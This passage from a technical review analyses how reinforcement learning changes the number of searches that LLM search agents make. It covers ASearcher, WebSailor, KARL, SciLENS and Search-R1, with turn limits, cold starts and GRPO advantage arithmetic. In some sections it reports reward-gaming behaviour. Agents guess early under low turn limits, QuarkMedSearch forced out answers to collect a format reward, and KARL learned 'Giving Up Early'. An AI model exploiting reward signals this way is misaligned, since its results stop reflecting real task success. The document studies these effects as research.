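Version 4 gives the higher counts in its abstract and introduction, but its section on training curves still has the older ones. The two sets are compatible because they describe different points in a longer training process. In version 4, training has two stages. The first uses questions of mixed difficulty, including some that take only a few tool calls, and the second keeps only questions that require at least five. In their analysis of the agent's vocabulary, Gao and colleagues associate the second stage with changes after step 200, where the older figures stop. The older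 figures therefore appear to describe the end of the first stage, and the newer ones the second.

The project's page, *ASearcher* (2025), supports this account. On August 30, about three weeks after the first technical report, it announced a second version of the agent with "improved training data", and the model followed on September 18. Version 4 gives the same 128-turn limit for all of training, so a higher limit does not explain why the longest episodes grew from 70 calls to more than 100. The likely causes are harder questions and additional training. But if the longest episodes now take more than 100 turns, the limit may have begun to restrict their length.

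These counts are all for the longest episodes, and the averages are much lower. According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the average from 1.67 tool calls per episode to more than 20 in their later conference paper, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*. The average for the full training procedure was 26.59, about a quarter of the figure in the abstract of version 4.

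In a 400,000-token episode, the total counts everything the model generates, including its summaries of web pages. The model's input at each turn stays below about 10,000 tokens, because the software discards its earlier reasoning, keeps short summaries and tool calls, and passes on only the last 25,000 characters of this history.

If the episodes with the most tokens were also those with the most turns, they averaged about 4,000 tokens per turn (400,000 over 100 turns). The older figures give about 2,100 to 3,750 tokens per call, depending on whether the 150,000 tokens were spread over 70 calls or 40. These estimates are rough because the papers give most of the figures only as "more than" some number. They suggest that token counts grew mostly because agents took more turns, and perhaps partly because each turn contained more text.

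### Limit, questions or live web?

Set side by side, the systems seem to show that counts rise with the limit:

| Agent | Starting model | Documents | Limit per episode | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Stored Wikipedia | 4 actions, including the answer | Mean of about 2 searches |
| DeepResearcher | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Live web | 10 tool calls | Rising, longest on four-hop questions |
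| ASearcher, smaller agents | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Stored Wikipedia | 32 turns | About 6 queries |
| ASearcher, largest agent | QwQ-32B | Live web | 128 turns | Mean of 26.59 tool calls, more than 100 in the longest episodes |

But the starting model, the questions and the tools changed along with the limit. QwQ-32B is larger than the other models and already reasons at length. The ASearcher questions were selected or written to require several searches. The agents in the last three rows can also visit pages, which Search-R1 can't do. From the table alone, any of these differences could explain the higher counts.

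An experiment in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* separates two of them. Gao and colleagues took the agent as it stood after the first stage and trained it for 200 more steps in four different ways:

| Questions in the additional training | Turn limit | Mean tool calls | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that require at least five tool calls | 128 | 26.59 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
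| The same | 10 | 3.48 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| The mixed questions of the first stage | 128 | 5.40 | 51.6 | 43.0 |
| Questions from AFM, another agent project | 128 | 4.12 | 50.9 | 39.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the turn limit, and the average with the lower limit is less than a seventh of the average with the higher one. This is the best evidence in either project that the limit matters.

The drop is surprisingly large. If the agent had kept trying to search more than 20 times and the software had cut it off, the average would have been close to ten. An average of 3.48 means that it usually stopped long before the limit, and with fewer calls than the questions were supposed to require. The reward may explain this. An episode that reaches the limit without an answer presumably earns nothing, while an early guess is sometimes right, so training on hard questions with a low limit may favor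 guessing early over searching longer. Both scores are lower than the 52.8 and 42.1 at the end of the first stage, which fits this explanation, but the declines are small. GAIA here has only 103 questions, so 3.6 points is fewer than four questions.

A high turn limit did little to increase the number of calls without hard questions. With a limit of 128 turns, the agent averaged 5.40 calls on the mixed questions and 4.12 on the AFM questions. The mixed-question average was 5.40 even after 200 additional training steps, so it was probably not much higher at step 200 of the first stage, far below the 40 or more calls in the longest episodes at that point.

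Part of the gap between 5.40 and 26.59 comes from the change of questions rather than from learning, because the counts were taken during training and the second stage leaves out every question that takes fewer than five calls. Testing both agents on the same questions would show how much of the gap remains. The agent trained on hard questions scored seven or eight points higher on both benchmarks, which suggests a real difference in ability.

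All four runs used the same kind of tools, so the experiment doesn't show what the live web adds. Zheng and colleagues consider training on it a "fundamental requirement" for research skills that work in practice. In their tests on Bamboogle, a set of questions that go beyond Wikipedia, DeepResearcher answered 72.8% correctly, while R1-Searcher answered 65.6% correctly even with access to the web. But the two agents also differ in training questions, rewards and ways of reading pages.

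Gao and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained agents with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on stored Wikipedia, trained others of the same sizes on the live web, and tested all of them on the live web. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on Wikipedia answered 62.9% of questions correctly according to a judging model, and the one trained on the web 61.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter agents, the figures were 65.6% and 64.5%. By word overlap, the web-trained agent was ahead at the larger size and slightly behind at the smaller one. In the same tests, DeepResearcher scored 58.3% and the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent 59.0%. Wikipedia contains the answers to most of these questions, so the tests may understate what an agent can learn from the web. Even so, the results don't suggest that an agent must train on the web to use it.

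These results measure accuracy, and Gao and colleagues plot the smaller agents' query counts only for training on Wikipedia. The most useful evidence on counts comes from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, who trained Qwen3-8B, a model about as small as DeepResearcher's, on the synthetic questions from ASearcher. The agent searched only stored documents, from Wikipedia and from BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection built around hard-to-find facts, and learned to carry out more than ten retrieval turns reliably. Wu and colleagues report that standard one- and two-hop question sets such as HotpotQA do not produce searches this long. Long searches can therefore develop without the live web, and in a much smaller model than QwQ-32B, if the questions require them and the turn limit allows them.

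## What changes when the agent has already been taught long searches?

Most of the agents whose search counts rose in 2025 began reinforcement learning without seeing examples of long searches. Other groups first train the model to imitate example episodes, a supervised stage called a cold start. If those episodes contain long searches, the search count does not start low. In runs that began this way, or with a model that already searched at length, the count has stayed level, fallen, or fallen and then risen.

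Reinforcement learning may add searches when an agent searches too little and remove them when it searches too much, which would explain both these runs and the earlier ones. The evidence supports this fairly well, but in several systems the reward or the limit on episode length could have caused the same changes.

### How WebSailor teaches long searches

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) argues that ordinary multi-hop questions don't prepare an agent for hard searches, because each fact leads directly to the next. The group, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, wrote a program that produces less orderly questions. It starts from a rare entry in the database Wikidata, searches the web for facts about it, and keeps adding related people, places and things until they form a network with many cross-connections. It then turns part of the network into a question and blurs the details, much as the ASearcher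 program does.

One question describes an early Christian hymn writer who died around the middle of the fifth century. The agent must name a scientific reconstruction of past environmental conditions that ends in the year the writer died. The answer is a tree-ring chronology for the years 300 to 450. No single clue identifies it, so the agent has to guess which writer the question describes, find the year of death, and look for reconstructions that end in that year. If the guess is wrong, it has to start again. OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of these questions.

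To get example episodes, Li and colleagues had strong open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B attempt the questions. They kept an episode only if it met three conditions:

- The final answer was correct.
- The episode was no longer than 32,000 tokens.
- It contained more than five tool calls.

The last condition matters most for the search count. A model that imitates only episodes with at least six calls has no examples of stopping after one or two, even when that would be enough. The token limit has the opposite effect because it excludes searches that need more text. Li and colleagues set the limit because the models they trained handle long texts less well than the models that produced the episodes.

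Li and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in the examples. They kept only the actions and the tool outputs, and had another model write a short justification for each action. The original reasoning, from QwQ-32B and similar models, was so long that a few dozen tool calls could fill the context, the text a model can take in at once. Just over 2,000 examples were enough for the cold start.

The examples are useful because reinforcement learning can't improve a model on a question it never gets right. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering a hard question correctly and makes eight attempts. All eight fail 85% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing to the update. If the cold start raises the chance to 20%, all eight fail only 17% of the time.

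### Refilling a batch with duplicates

After the cold start, WebSailor trains with DUPO (duplicating sampling policy optimization), a variant of GRPO. Like DAPO, DUPO removes questions on which all attempts get the same score. DAPO then has to run new episodes to refill the batch. This is slow for search agents because each episode can involve dozens of tool calls, and the new episodes may have to wait until the first ones have finished.

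DUPO avoids the additional episodes. Before training, it discards questions that the model answers correctly in all eight attempts. During training, it replaces each question that drops out of a batch with a copy of another, chosen at random from the questions in that batch whose attempts had mixed results. If 24 of 64 questions drop out, for example, the remaining 40 fill all 64 places, and each counts 1.6 times on average. Li and colleagues report that this is about two to three times as fast as DAPO's method.

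Random copying doesn't change the expected number of searches compared with the 40 remaining questions, but it makes the average noisier, because a question with unusually long episodes may be counted two or three times. It also doesn't remove the upward drift that filtering can cause.

The reward gives 0.9 for a correct answer, as judged by a language model, and 0.1 for correct format. An episode can contain at most 30 tool calls. Li and colleagues trained for only 50 steps because each step had to wait for its slowest episodes.

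### The same model with and without examples

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both with and without the cold start. The model with the cold start made many tool calls from the beginning of reinforcement learning, and the number remained stable, while the number for the other model rose steadily but stayed much lower. Accuracy rose more in the run without the cold start, where it started lower, but the model with the cold start was still clearly better at the end. The difference was largest on the English version of BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts.

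Because both runs start from the same 32-billion-parameter model, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of the starting point than any comparison between different groups. The same model can produce a rising or a level curve depending on what it has learned beforehand. Reinforcement learning still improved the prepared model while its number of searches stayed level, so a level count doesn't mean that training had no effect. The success rate of a single attempt improved proportionally more than the chance of succeeding at least once in three, which suggests that the agent was learning to do the kind of search it already knew more reliably.

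Li and colleagues conclude that a cold start is indispensable for such difficult questions, and that the model without one could not master long searches. That is hard to know after 50 steps, because the model's count was still rising. The largest ASearcher agent also reached far longer searches without any example episodes from stronger models, although it started from a model that already reasoned at length and trained for many more steps.

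The comparison also provides little evidence about whether training removes unnecessary searches. The finished WebSailor agent sometimes makes several tool calls on simple questions. Li and colleagues found that in such cases the agent was often checking its answer against another source, so they don't regard the habit as purely a fault. But the habit remained after 50 training steps with a reward that didn't penalize additional calls. The limit of 30 calls may also have helped keep the curve level, because the count was already high and had little room to rise.

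A successor, WebSailor-V2, reached 35.3% accuracy on the English BrowseComp in the comparison published in *QuarkMedSearch*, compared with 10.5% for the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor. We can't infer from these scores whether it searches more, since better queries or better reading could also have raised its accuracy.

*REDSearcher* starts teaching even earlier, in a stage between the model's general training and its training on complete search episodes. The model first practises separate skills on synthetic data, such as picking out relevant evidence and dividing a vague goal into steps. It then practises long sequences of tool calls in a simulated environment, which costs less than using the real web. If an agent's starting point determines whether its search count rises or falls during reinforcement learning, the count should stay level or fall for an agent prepared this thoroughly.

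### Four systems from 2026

Four systems published between March and September 2026 started reinforcement learning from models that could already do long searches. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes an agent for searching fixed document collections. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search a local database of about 12 million academic records. The other two are QuarkMedSearch, the medical search agent, and *SearchArt*, from Huawei Cloud.

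| System and questions | Model before reinforcement learning | What the reward depends on | Limit per episode | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor, no cold start | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Answer, with a small part for format | 30 tool calls | Rises but stays low |
| WebSailor, cold start | The same model after about 2,000 examples | The same | 30 tool calls | High and stable |
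| KARL, hard-to-find facts | GLM 4.5 Air | Answer | 200 steps | Median falls from 50 steps to 20 |
| KARL, biomedical reports | GLM 4.5 Air | Share of required points covered | 50 steps | Median rises from 4 steps to 6 |
| QuarkMedSearch | Tongyi DeepResearch after further examples | Answer, reduced for bad format | 128 tool calls in tests | Falls, for correct answers |
| SearchArt | Qwen3.5-27B after examples | Answer, format and number of turns | 100 turns | Drops sharply, then holds steady |
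| SciLENS | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking after about 20,000 examples | Format and a checklist for each question | 200 tool rounds in tests | About 48 calls, a dip, nearly 58, then about 53 |

The starting models differed in how they had learned to search. Tongyi DeepResearch was already a specialised search agent before the QuarkMedSearch group trained it on more example episodes. SearchArt and SciLENS each began with a more general model and used a cold start. The Databricks group started directly from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model whose developers had already trained it to use tools. On hard questions, GLM 4.5 Air often searched until it hit the 200-step limit without settling on an answer.

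KARL also has no continuous training curve. The model attempts a large set of questions and is trained on the stored episodes, then the improved model produces new episodes. KARL uses two such rounds, so there are three agents to compare: the original model, the agent after one round, and the agent after two.

### Which searches disappear

It would be circular to say that an agent searches too much just because training reduced the count, so we need a separate measure of excess. *KARL* has one, because its test questions come with a list of the documents needed to answer them. It uses 87 questions from BrowseComp-Plus on which all three agents found every needed document in both of their attempts, and counts how many searches each agent made before and after it had all the documents.

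Over the two rounds of training, the number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then to 32, while the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 64% and then to 71%. The agents made most of their searches after they had found all the documents, and most of the reduction was in these later searches, although the agents also got a little faster at finding the documents. In episodes that ended with a wrong answer, the later searches fell from 134.0 to 56.5.

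Some of the later searches are useful. An agent may have missed the relevant sentence in a document it retrieved, or it may search again to check its conclusion. In one episode, the trained agent found the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches before giving it. But many of the original searches probably contributed little, since accuracy rose by 18 percentage points while the number of searches fell by about two thirds.

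The agent may also have needed fewer searches because it remembered more. When its history gets too long, KARL has the model summarise it, and reinforcement learning trains these summaries along with the searches. To test how much the summaries matter, the group had one model search and another summarise. A version of KARL trained only on hard-to-find facts scored 0.57 with its own summaries and 0.46 with the untrained model's. An agent that loses track of what it has found may search for it again, so better summaries could reduce the number of searches even if the agent got no better at judging when to stop. The group reports no search counts for this test.

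In *QuarkMedSearch*, tool calls per correct answer also fell, from 28.09 to 24.01 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and from 40.03 to 37.12 on the English version. Over the same stage of training, accuracy rose from 55.36% to 57.55% in Chinese and from 45.47% to 47.03% in English.

The additional correct answers alone can't account for the fall. Suppose the agent still answered all the questions it had answered before, with the same number of calls, and needed no calls for the new ones. The average would then be about 27.0 in Chinese and 38.7 in English, both higher than the reported figures. The agent must have made fewer calls on questions it could already answer, unless it also stopped answering some questions correctly that took long searches and gained others that took short ones. For the cold start, the group had selected the shortest correct episode for each question, but the agent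 trained on these episodes still made more searches than it needed.

Shorter episodes can also come from worse judgment. After training, KARL more often did what the Databricks group calls "Giving Up Early". In one case, it had already retrieved the sports statistics it needed, but it kept looking for a page with the total instead of calculating it, and stopped after 13 queries without an answer. The group suggests that the agent may have learned a false connection between short episodes and correct answers.

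Other early stops are harder to classify. On one question whose answer must meet five conditions, the original model tried to verify them all and used up its 200 steps. KARL answered once most were met, after 57 steps in one attempt and only 7 in another. Stopping there risks a wrong answer, but a correct guess earns the full reward, while an unfinished search earns nothing.

### Longer on one task, shorter on another

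KARL trains on two kinds of questions, and the number of steps fell for one and rose for the other. For hard-to-find facts, the median episode in the training data fell from 50 steps to 20 after the first round. For biomedical questions that require a short report, it rose from 4 steps to 6. This is what we would expect if the model had searched too much on the first task and too little on the second, and training corrected both. Because a single model learned both tasks in the same run, differences between models or training algorithms can't explain the opposite changes.

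The amount of relevant material is another, independent reason to think that four steps were too few. If the last step is the answer, the agent makes three searches, which return at most 60 passages in total. The biomedical test questions have an average of 50 relevant passages each, and a good report has to cover about seven separate points. Three searches would have to be very precise to find most of this material. A question about a hard-to-find fact, by comparison, has about three relevant documents and one correct answer.

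But the two tasks also have different rewards. A report scores higher for each additional point it covers, so another search can improve the score even when the agent already has a reasonable answer. When the task is to find a single fact, more searching can't raise the score once the agent has it. The difference in direction could come from the rewards as much as from the number of searches at the start.

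The training questions changed too. In each round, the current model writes its own questions and the group removes those it always or never answers correctly, so the medians before and after come from different questions. For hard-to-find facts, *KARL* has better evidence from a fixed set of questions. On that set, the version trained only on this task had shorter episodes, whether the model got a question right in all, some or none of 16 attempts. The largest drop, from an average of 51.1 steps to 36.3, was on the questions it got right all 16 times. The rise from 4 steps to 6 on biomedical questions has no such check, so the evidence for it is weaker.

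### Limits that make long episodes fail

An outcome reward doesn't penalize searches, so it can lower their number only if longer attempts at the same question fail more often than shorter ones. A limit on episode length can make longer attempts fail more often even if every search is useful.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question with a limit of 200 steps. Four attempts finish after 50 steps, and two of them are correct. The other four reach the limit without an answer. The correct attempts average 50 steps, while all eight together average 125. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely, so the agent learns to finish sooner. If the four unfinished attempts would have succeeded after 250 steps, they were too long only relative to the limit.

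Many episodes in the 2026 systems ended this way. KARL's first set of training episodes has a marked cluster at exactly 200 steps, which is gone in the second set. In *QuarkMedSearch*, the share of episodes that failed to finish within the allowed calls and context fell from before reinforcement learning to after it, from about 32% to about 28% on the Chinese BrowseComp and from about 42% to about 37% on the English version.

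KARL's training excluded questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts, but episodes on these questions still became shorter. The limit can't have caused any of those attempts to fail. This is only a partial check, however, because the agent may have learned to stop sooner on questions where it often hit the limit and then done the same on all questions.

The Databricks group also tested the trained agent with different step limits. Accuracy rose as the limit increased from 10 to 200 steps, then levelled off between 200 and 400. Another training run would be needed to find out whether the agent would have learned to search for longer if trained with a higher limit.

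Rewards can increase the pressure to finish. QuarkMedSearch initially used a reward that gave credit for correct format even when the answer was wrong. The agent learned to force out an answer before it ran out of context to collect the format reward, while accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. The final version gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 1 when both are right. The agent now gains reward from finishing only if its answer might be correct. This removes one cause of short episodes, though an agent that runs out of context still loses its chance to answer.

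### Paying for the number of turns

SearchArt reports that many of the longest training episodes consisted of repetitive searches that produced little, and it introduces a penalty for redundant tool use. The reward also includes a separate term that depends directly on the number of turns. With a limit of 100 turns, this term is highest, at 1, between 20 and 70 turns. It falls to 0 at 10 and 80 turns and approaches −1 at either extreme.

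The sharp early drop in tool calls is therefore poor evidence that an outcome reward makes agents more efficient. About 21% of the example searches in the group's synthetic data have at least 80 turns, although the cold start leaves out any above 100. The model therefore learned from some searches of a length that the next stage of training penalised, and the early drop could be the agent adjusting to that penalty.

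Despite the drop, the finished agent takes more turns on average than the model it came from. On the English BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 34.1 turns before any of this training, and *SearchArt* reports 37.6 for the final agent. The median was 20 for both, but the 90th percentile rose from 81.0 turns to 98.8. Most likely, the cold start lengthened the searches and reinforcement learning then reversed only part of the increase. However, the training curve and the test results cover different questions, so we can't use them to determine how much each stage contributed.

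### A count that ended higher than it began

The starting-point explanation fits SciLENS least well. SciLENS first learned to imitate about 20,000 episodes by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, so it began reinforcement learning with around 48 tool calls per episode. Over 1,200 training steps, the count dipped briefly, rose to nearly 58, and settled at about 53. The reward rose steeply and then levelled off, without a similar dip or peak.

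In Zheng and colleagues' explanation of the three phases, the agent first drops redundant calls, partly to avoid formatting errors, then searches more widely to meet the reward's evidence requirements, and finally becomes more efficient. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A starting count that was simply too high or too low wouldn't explain the pattern, because we would expect the count to move steadily towards a better level rather than fall, overshoot and come back.

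The reward may explain why the final count is higher. For each question, a language model writes a checklist of weighted criteria, which cover how well the agent plans and uses evidence as well as the answer. An agent can score higher on such a checklist by continuing to search after it has found the answer. In one episode, SciLENS found the requested statistic about a parasitic disease in a 2007 paper, then looked through later papers that cited it to check whether researchers still accepted the figure. A reward based only on the answer would give no credit for this check. With a checklist that values evidence, 48 calls may have been too few, though that number would be excessive for many factual questions.

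The count also includes calls that aren't searches. SciLENS has twelve tools, including ones for following citations, summarising text and drawing charts. Retrieval accounted for 86% of its calls on test questions about scientific facts, but only 61% on questions that required a chart. The five additional calls at the end of training could therefore include charts or citation lookups as well as searches.

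Zheng and colleagues trained one version without the planning criteria and another without the evidence criteria. Both scored lower than the full system, but they report only the scores, not the number of calls. If the version without the evidence criteria also made fewer calls, that would support the view that the reward raised the count. If its count still rose from 48 to 53, the rise would need another explanation, perhaps the examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 or the difficulty of the questions.

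## Why does rewarding only the answer raise the number of searches?

An outcome reward can systematically change how often an agent searches only if searching affects whether the answer is correct. Training makes attempts with more searches more likely if they succeed more often than other attempts at the same question, and less likely if they succeed less often. This would explain why the number of searches rises in agents that start with too few and falls in agents that start with too many. Experiments with broken search tools mostly support this explanation, but some agents searched more and more with a tool that never returned anything.

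### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model in GRPO training attempts a question eight times, searching once in four attempts and three times in the other four. It answers correctly in one of the one-search attempts and three of the three-search attempts. Half of the eight rewards are 1 and half are 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

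| Searches in the attempt | Correct | Wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |

After its first search, the model either answered or searched again. On balance, the update makes it more likely to search again at that point than it was before, so it will more often make three searches.

If two attempts are correct in each half instead, the mean and standard deviation are still 0.5, but the average advantage is zero for both halves. The update then favors neither number of searches.

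More generally, let *f* be the share of attempts with many searches, *a* their accuracy, *b* the accuracy of the other attempts, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of the attempts with many searches is (1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*)/σ. Multiplying by their share gives their total weight in the update:

*f*(1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*)/σ

Whether training raises or lowers the number of searches depends only on the difference in accuracy, but the strength of the effect also depends on how often the model tries both options. If the model never searches more than once, *f* is zero, and training can't reinforce longer searches even if they would be useful.

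*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, reports a similar case with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialised in reasoning. Early in training, the model seldom managed to call the search engine, which the researchers attribute to its limited ability to follow instructions. It therefore had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO, it slowly learned to search and reached an average score of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. With GRPO, training collapsed and the score was 0.100.

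Chance also affects the number of searches when groups are small. If each of eight attempts has a 50% chance of success regardless of how often it searches, the four that search most and the four that search least will still have different numbers of correct answers about 73% of the time. The update then pushes the number of searches up or down. Over many questions, these random pushes should roughly cancel.

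Search-R1 uses PPO by default, with settings that make each token's advantage the final reward minus PPO's estimate of the reward at that point in the episode. Suppose the estimate after the first search is 0.5. If attempts that answer immediately are correct 25% of the time and attempts that search again are correct 75% of the time, their average advantages are −0.25 and +0.25. PPO therefore makes searching again more likely in this example, as GRPO does.

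The answer reward therefore already depends partly on the searches. In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues added a small reward for retrieving a passage that contained the correct answer, even if the agent then answered wrongly. With PPO, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.434 to 0.419. They suggest the extra reward was unnecessary because finding the right passage already makes a correct answer more likely.

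### Searching is free

None of these formulas includes a penalty for searching. Reinforcement learning often discounts delayed rewards, so that a slower route to the same result gets a smaller reward. Search-R1 sets the discount factor to 1, which removes the discount, so a correct answer gets the same reward after three searches as after one. A search can reduce the reward only indirectly, by using up one of the four actions or by adding misleading text.

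Training can therefore leave useless searches in place. Suppose that in every correct three-search attempt in the example, the second query had already found the answer. The third query would still receive the full advantage of +1. If the model sometimes stopped after two searches and was correct just as often, training would not favor two searches over three.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) looks for such faults in agents rewarded only for their answers. It finds episodes that repeat a query, contain malformed or empty queries, or answer from memory although the question requires a search. Episodes with these faults retrieve less of the relevant material and are correct less often. Training won't necessarily remove the repetition, because an agent probably repeats itself most on questions it finds hard, and GRPO discourages repetition only if it makes an attempt less successful than other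 attempts at the same question.

*SAAS* (2026) penalizes the agent for unnecessary searches. On questions that require a search, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. On questions it can answer without searching, it loses reward for every search. The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, so the agent can't get a higher reward by giving a quick wrong answer.

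In the tied example, where two attempts are correct in each half, suppose correct attempts received a penalty of 0.1 for each unnecessary search. The correct three-search attempts used two more searches than necessary, so they would receive a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. The average advantage would be +0.11 for one search and −0.11 for three, so training would favor the shorter attempts. In the original example, where three searches were much more accurate, training would still favor three searches with the same penalty.

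### Dividing by the length of an episode

The way GRPO averages its loss can also favor long episodes. It normally averages over the tokens within each episode before averaging over the episodes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this spreads the advantage of a long episode over more tokens, so each token gets a weaker penalty when the answer is wrong and a weaker reward when it is correct.

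Search-R1 counts only the tokens that the model wrote, so long retrieved passages don't weaken the penalty on each token. But each additional search adds tokens because the model has to write a query and usually some reasoning. If the model writes 100 tokens before each search and 100 after the last one, it writes 200 in an episode with one search and 400 in an episode with three. With an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.005 in the shorter episode and −0.0025 in the longer one.

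Suppose the first search has failed, and the model will answer wrongly whether it answers now or searches two more times first. Training discourages both choices, but searching only half as strongly, so the relative probability of searching rises. When the model will be correct either way, the division instead favors answering immediately.

It is unclear how much this changes the average. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions push responses to become longer because most attempts at them are wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and wrong attempts roughly balance within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect. The way advantages are calculated partly supports the second view. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven wrong attempts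 has −0.38, so correct and wrong attempts have equal total weight. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. With Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation, responses grew much less, and wrong answers on test problems were considerably shorter. The drawback, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), is that updates vary more from one batch to the next.

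Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that wrong answers lead to longer responses, but they dispute the reason. They note that a long episode has a weaker penalty per token but also more tokens to penalise. In their account, the penalty on a wrong answer also makes the token that ended the response less probable, so the model tends to keep writing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones, which fits both explanations.

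Either effect could contribute to a rising number of searches in search agents, but neither is specific to searching, because a model can also make its episodes longer by writing more between searches. In the tied example, dividing by length changes nothing on average, because the correct and wrong attempts with the same number of searches still cancel out.

### Random passages and empty results

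Breaking the search tool tests the explanation more directly. If agents search because searching improves their answers, they should stop when the results make their answers worse. If the results don't affect the answers, the reward favors neither more searching nor less.

A large set of retrained Search-R1 agents from May 2026 includes both cases. The set covers Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, trained with PPO and GRPO. Each agent was trained on either Natural Questions or HotpotQA. Other runs varied the turn limit, told the model how many searches it had, or removed the written reasoning. All the agents answered the same six question sets, three single-fact and three multi-hop.

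In the runs with a broken tool, each search returned either three random, unrelated passages or no passages at all. These runs used 3-billion-parameter models:

| Results of each search | Starting model | Training | Searches per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Base | Three runs | From about 1.1 to 0 within about 150 steps |
| Nothing | Base | PPO, Natural Questions | From about 1.1 to about 3.2 |
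| Nothing | Base | PPO and GRPO, HotpotQA | Near 1 throughout |
| Nothing | Instruction-tuned | PPO, Natural Questions | Up to 4.5, then collapse to 0 |
| Nothing | Instruction-tuned | GRPO, Natural Questions | Near 1, then collapse to 0 |

(The peak of 4.5 is possible with a limit of four turns because the model can write more than one search in a turn.)

The runs with random passages turned out as expected. Irrelevant text can mislead a model that would otherwise have remembered the answer, so attempts without a search were correct more often. Training reinforced those attempts, even though the reward did not measure whether the search tool worked.

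A count of zero can also mean that the model's output has degenerated, as it did at the end of both instruction-tuned runs. In the follow-up study by Jin and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter base model also quickly learned to avoid searching when it was trained with PPO and a tool that returned random Wikipedia passages. It still averaged 0.241 on the seven benchmarks, not far below the 0.276 that the same model reached in *Search-R1* after training without a search tool. That score helps to rule out degeneration, and the model had evidently gone back to answering from memory.

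A search that returns nothing neither helps nor misleads the agent, and it carries no penalty until the agent runs out of turns. Answer-only training also doesn't reward the agent for giving up a useless tool, so the explanation predicts the flat curves. The two PPO runs on Natural Questions are harder to explain, because the agents learned to search more even though the searches returned nothing.

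### Why a mediocre search engine can produce the most searches

Most real search tools fall between useless and perfect. Jin and colleagues compared four search tools that used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query. One returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two were versions of E5, the usual retriever in Search-R1. One version finds the closest passages exactly, and the other uses a faster approximation.

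| Search tool | Share of needed material retrieved | Average exact match | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Quickly disappear |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Gradually increase |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate |

Training was also more stable with E5. Jin and colleagues think the BM25 agent searched more often because it needed several refined queries to find what it was looking for, whereas an agent with a better search tool could use fewer.

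A simple model shows why the number of searches can be highest with a mediocre tool. Suppose a question needs one fact, and each search has an independent chance *s* of finding it. A second search helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, so it adds *s*(1 − *s*) to the chance of finding the fact. It adds nothing if the tool is useless, 25 percentage points if the tool succeeds half the time, and only 9 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Because training reinforces additional searches in proportion to the accuracy they add, the incentive to search again is strongest when the tool succeeds about half the time.

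Real queries aren't independent. For example, rephrasing a query won't help if the fact is missing from the collection. BM25 was also worse only on some kinds of questions. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the BM25 agent retrieved more of the needed material and answered more questions correctly than the agent with approximate E5. This may be because it searched more, or because matching words works well for questions full of names. The comparison therefore supports the explanation but doesn't prove that poor results caused the additional searches.

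Missing documents provide another test, with less consistent results. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 Wikipedia copy lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A question has no effect under GRPO if every attempt fails, but their agent with a plain outcome reward answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, probably often from memory. All attempts were correct on 831 of them. The other 866 produced both correct and wrong answers, so they changed the model's weights even though the necessary evidence wasn't there to find. Training on such questions can reinforce a search merely because it came before a lucky guess.

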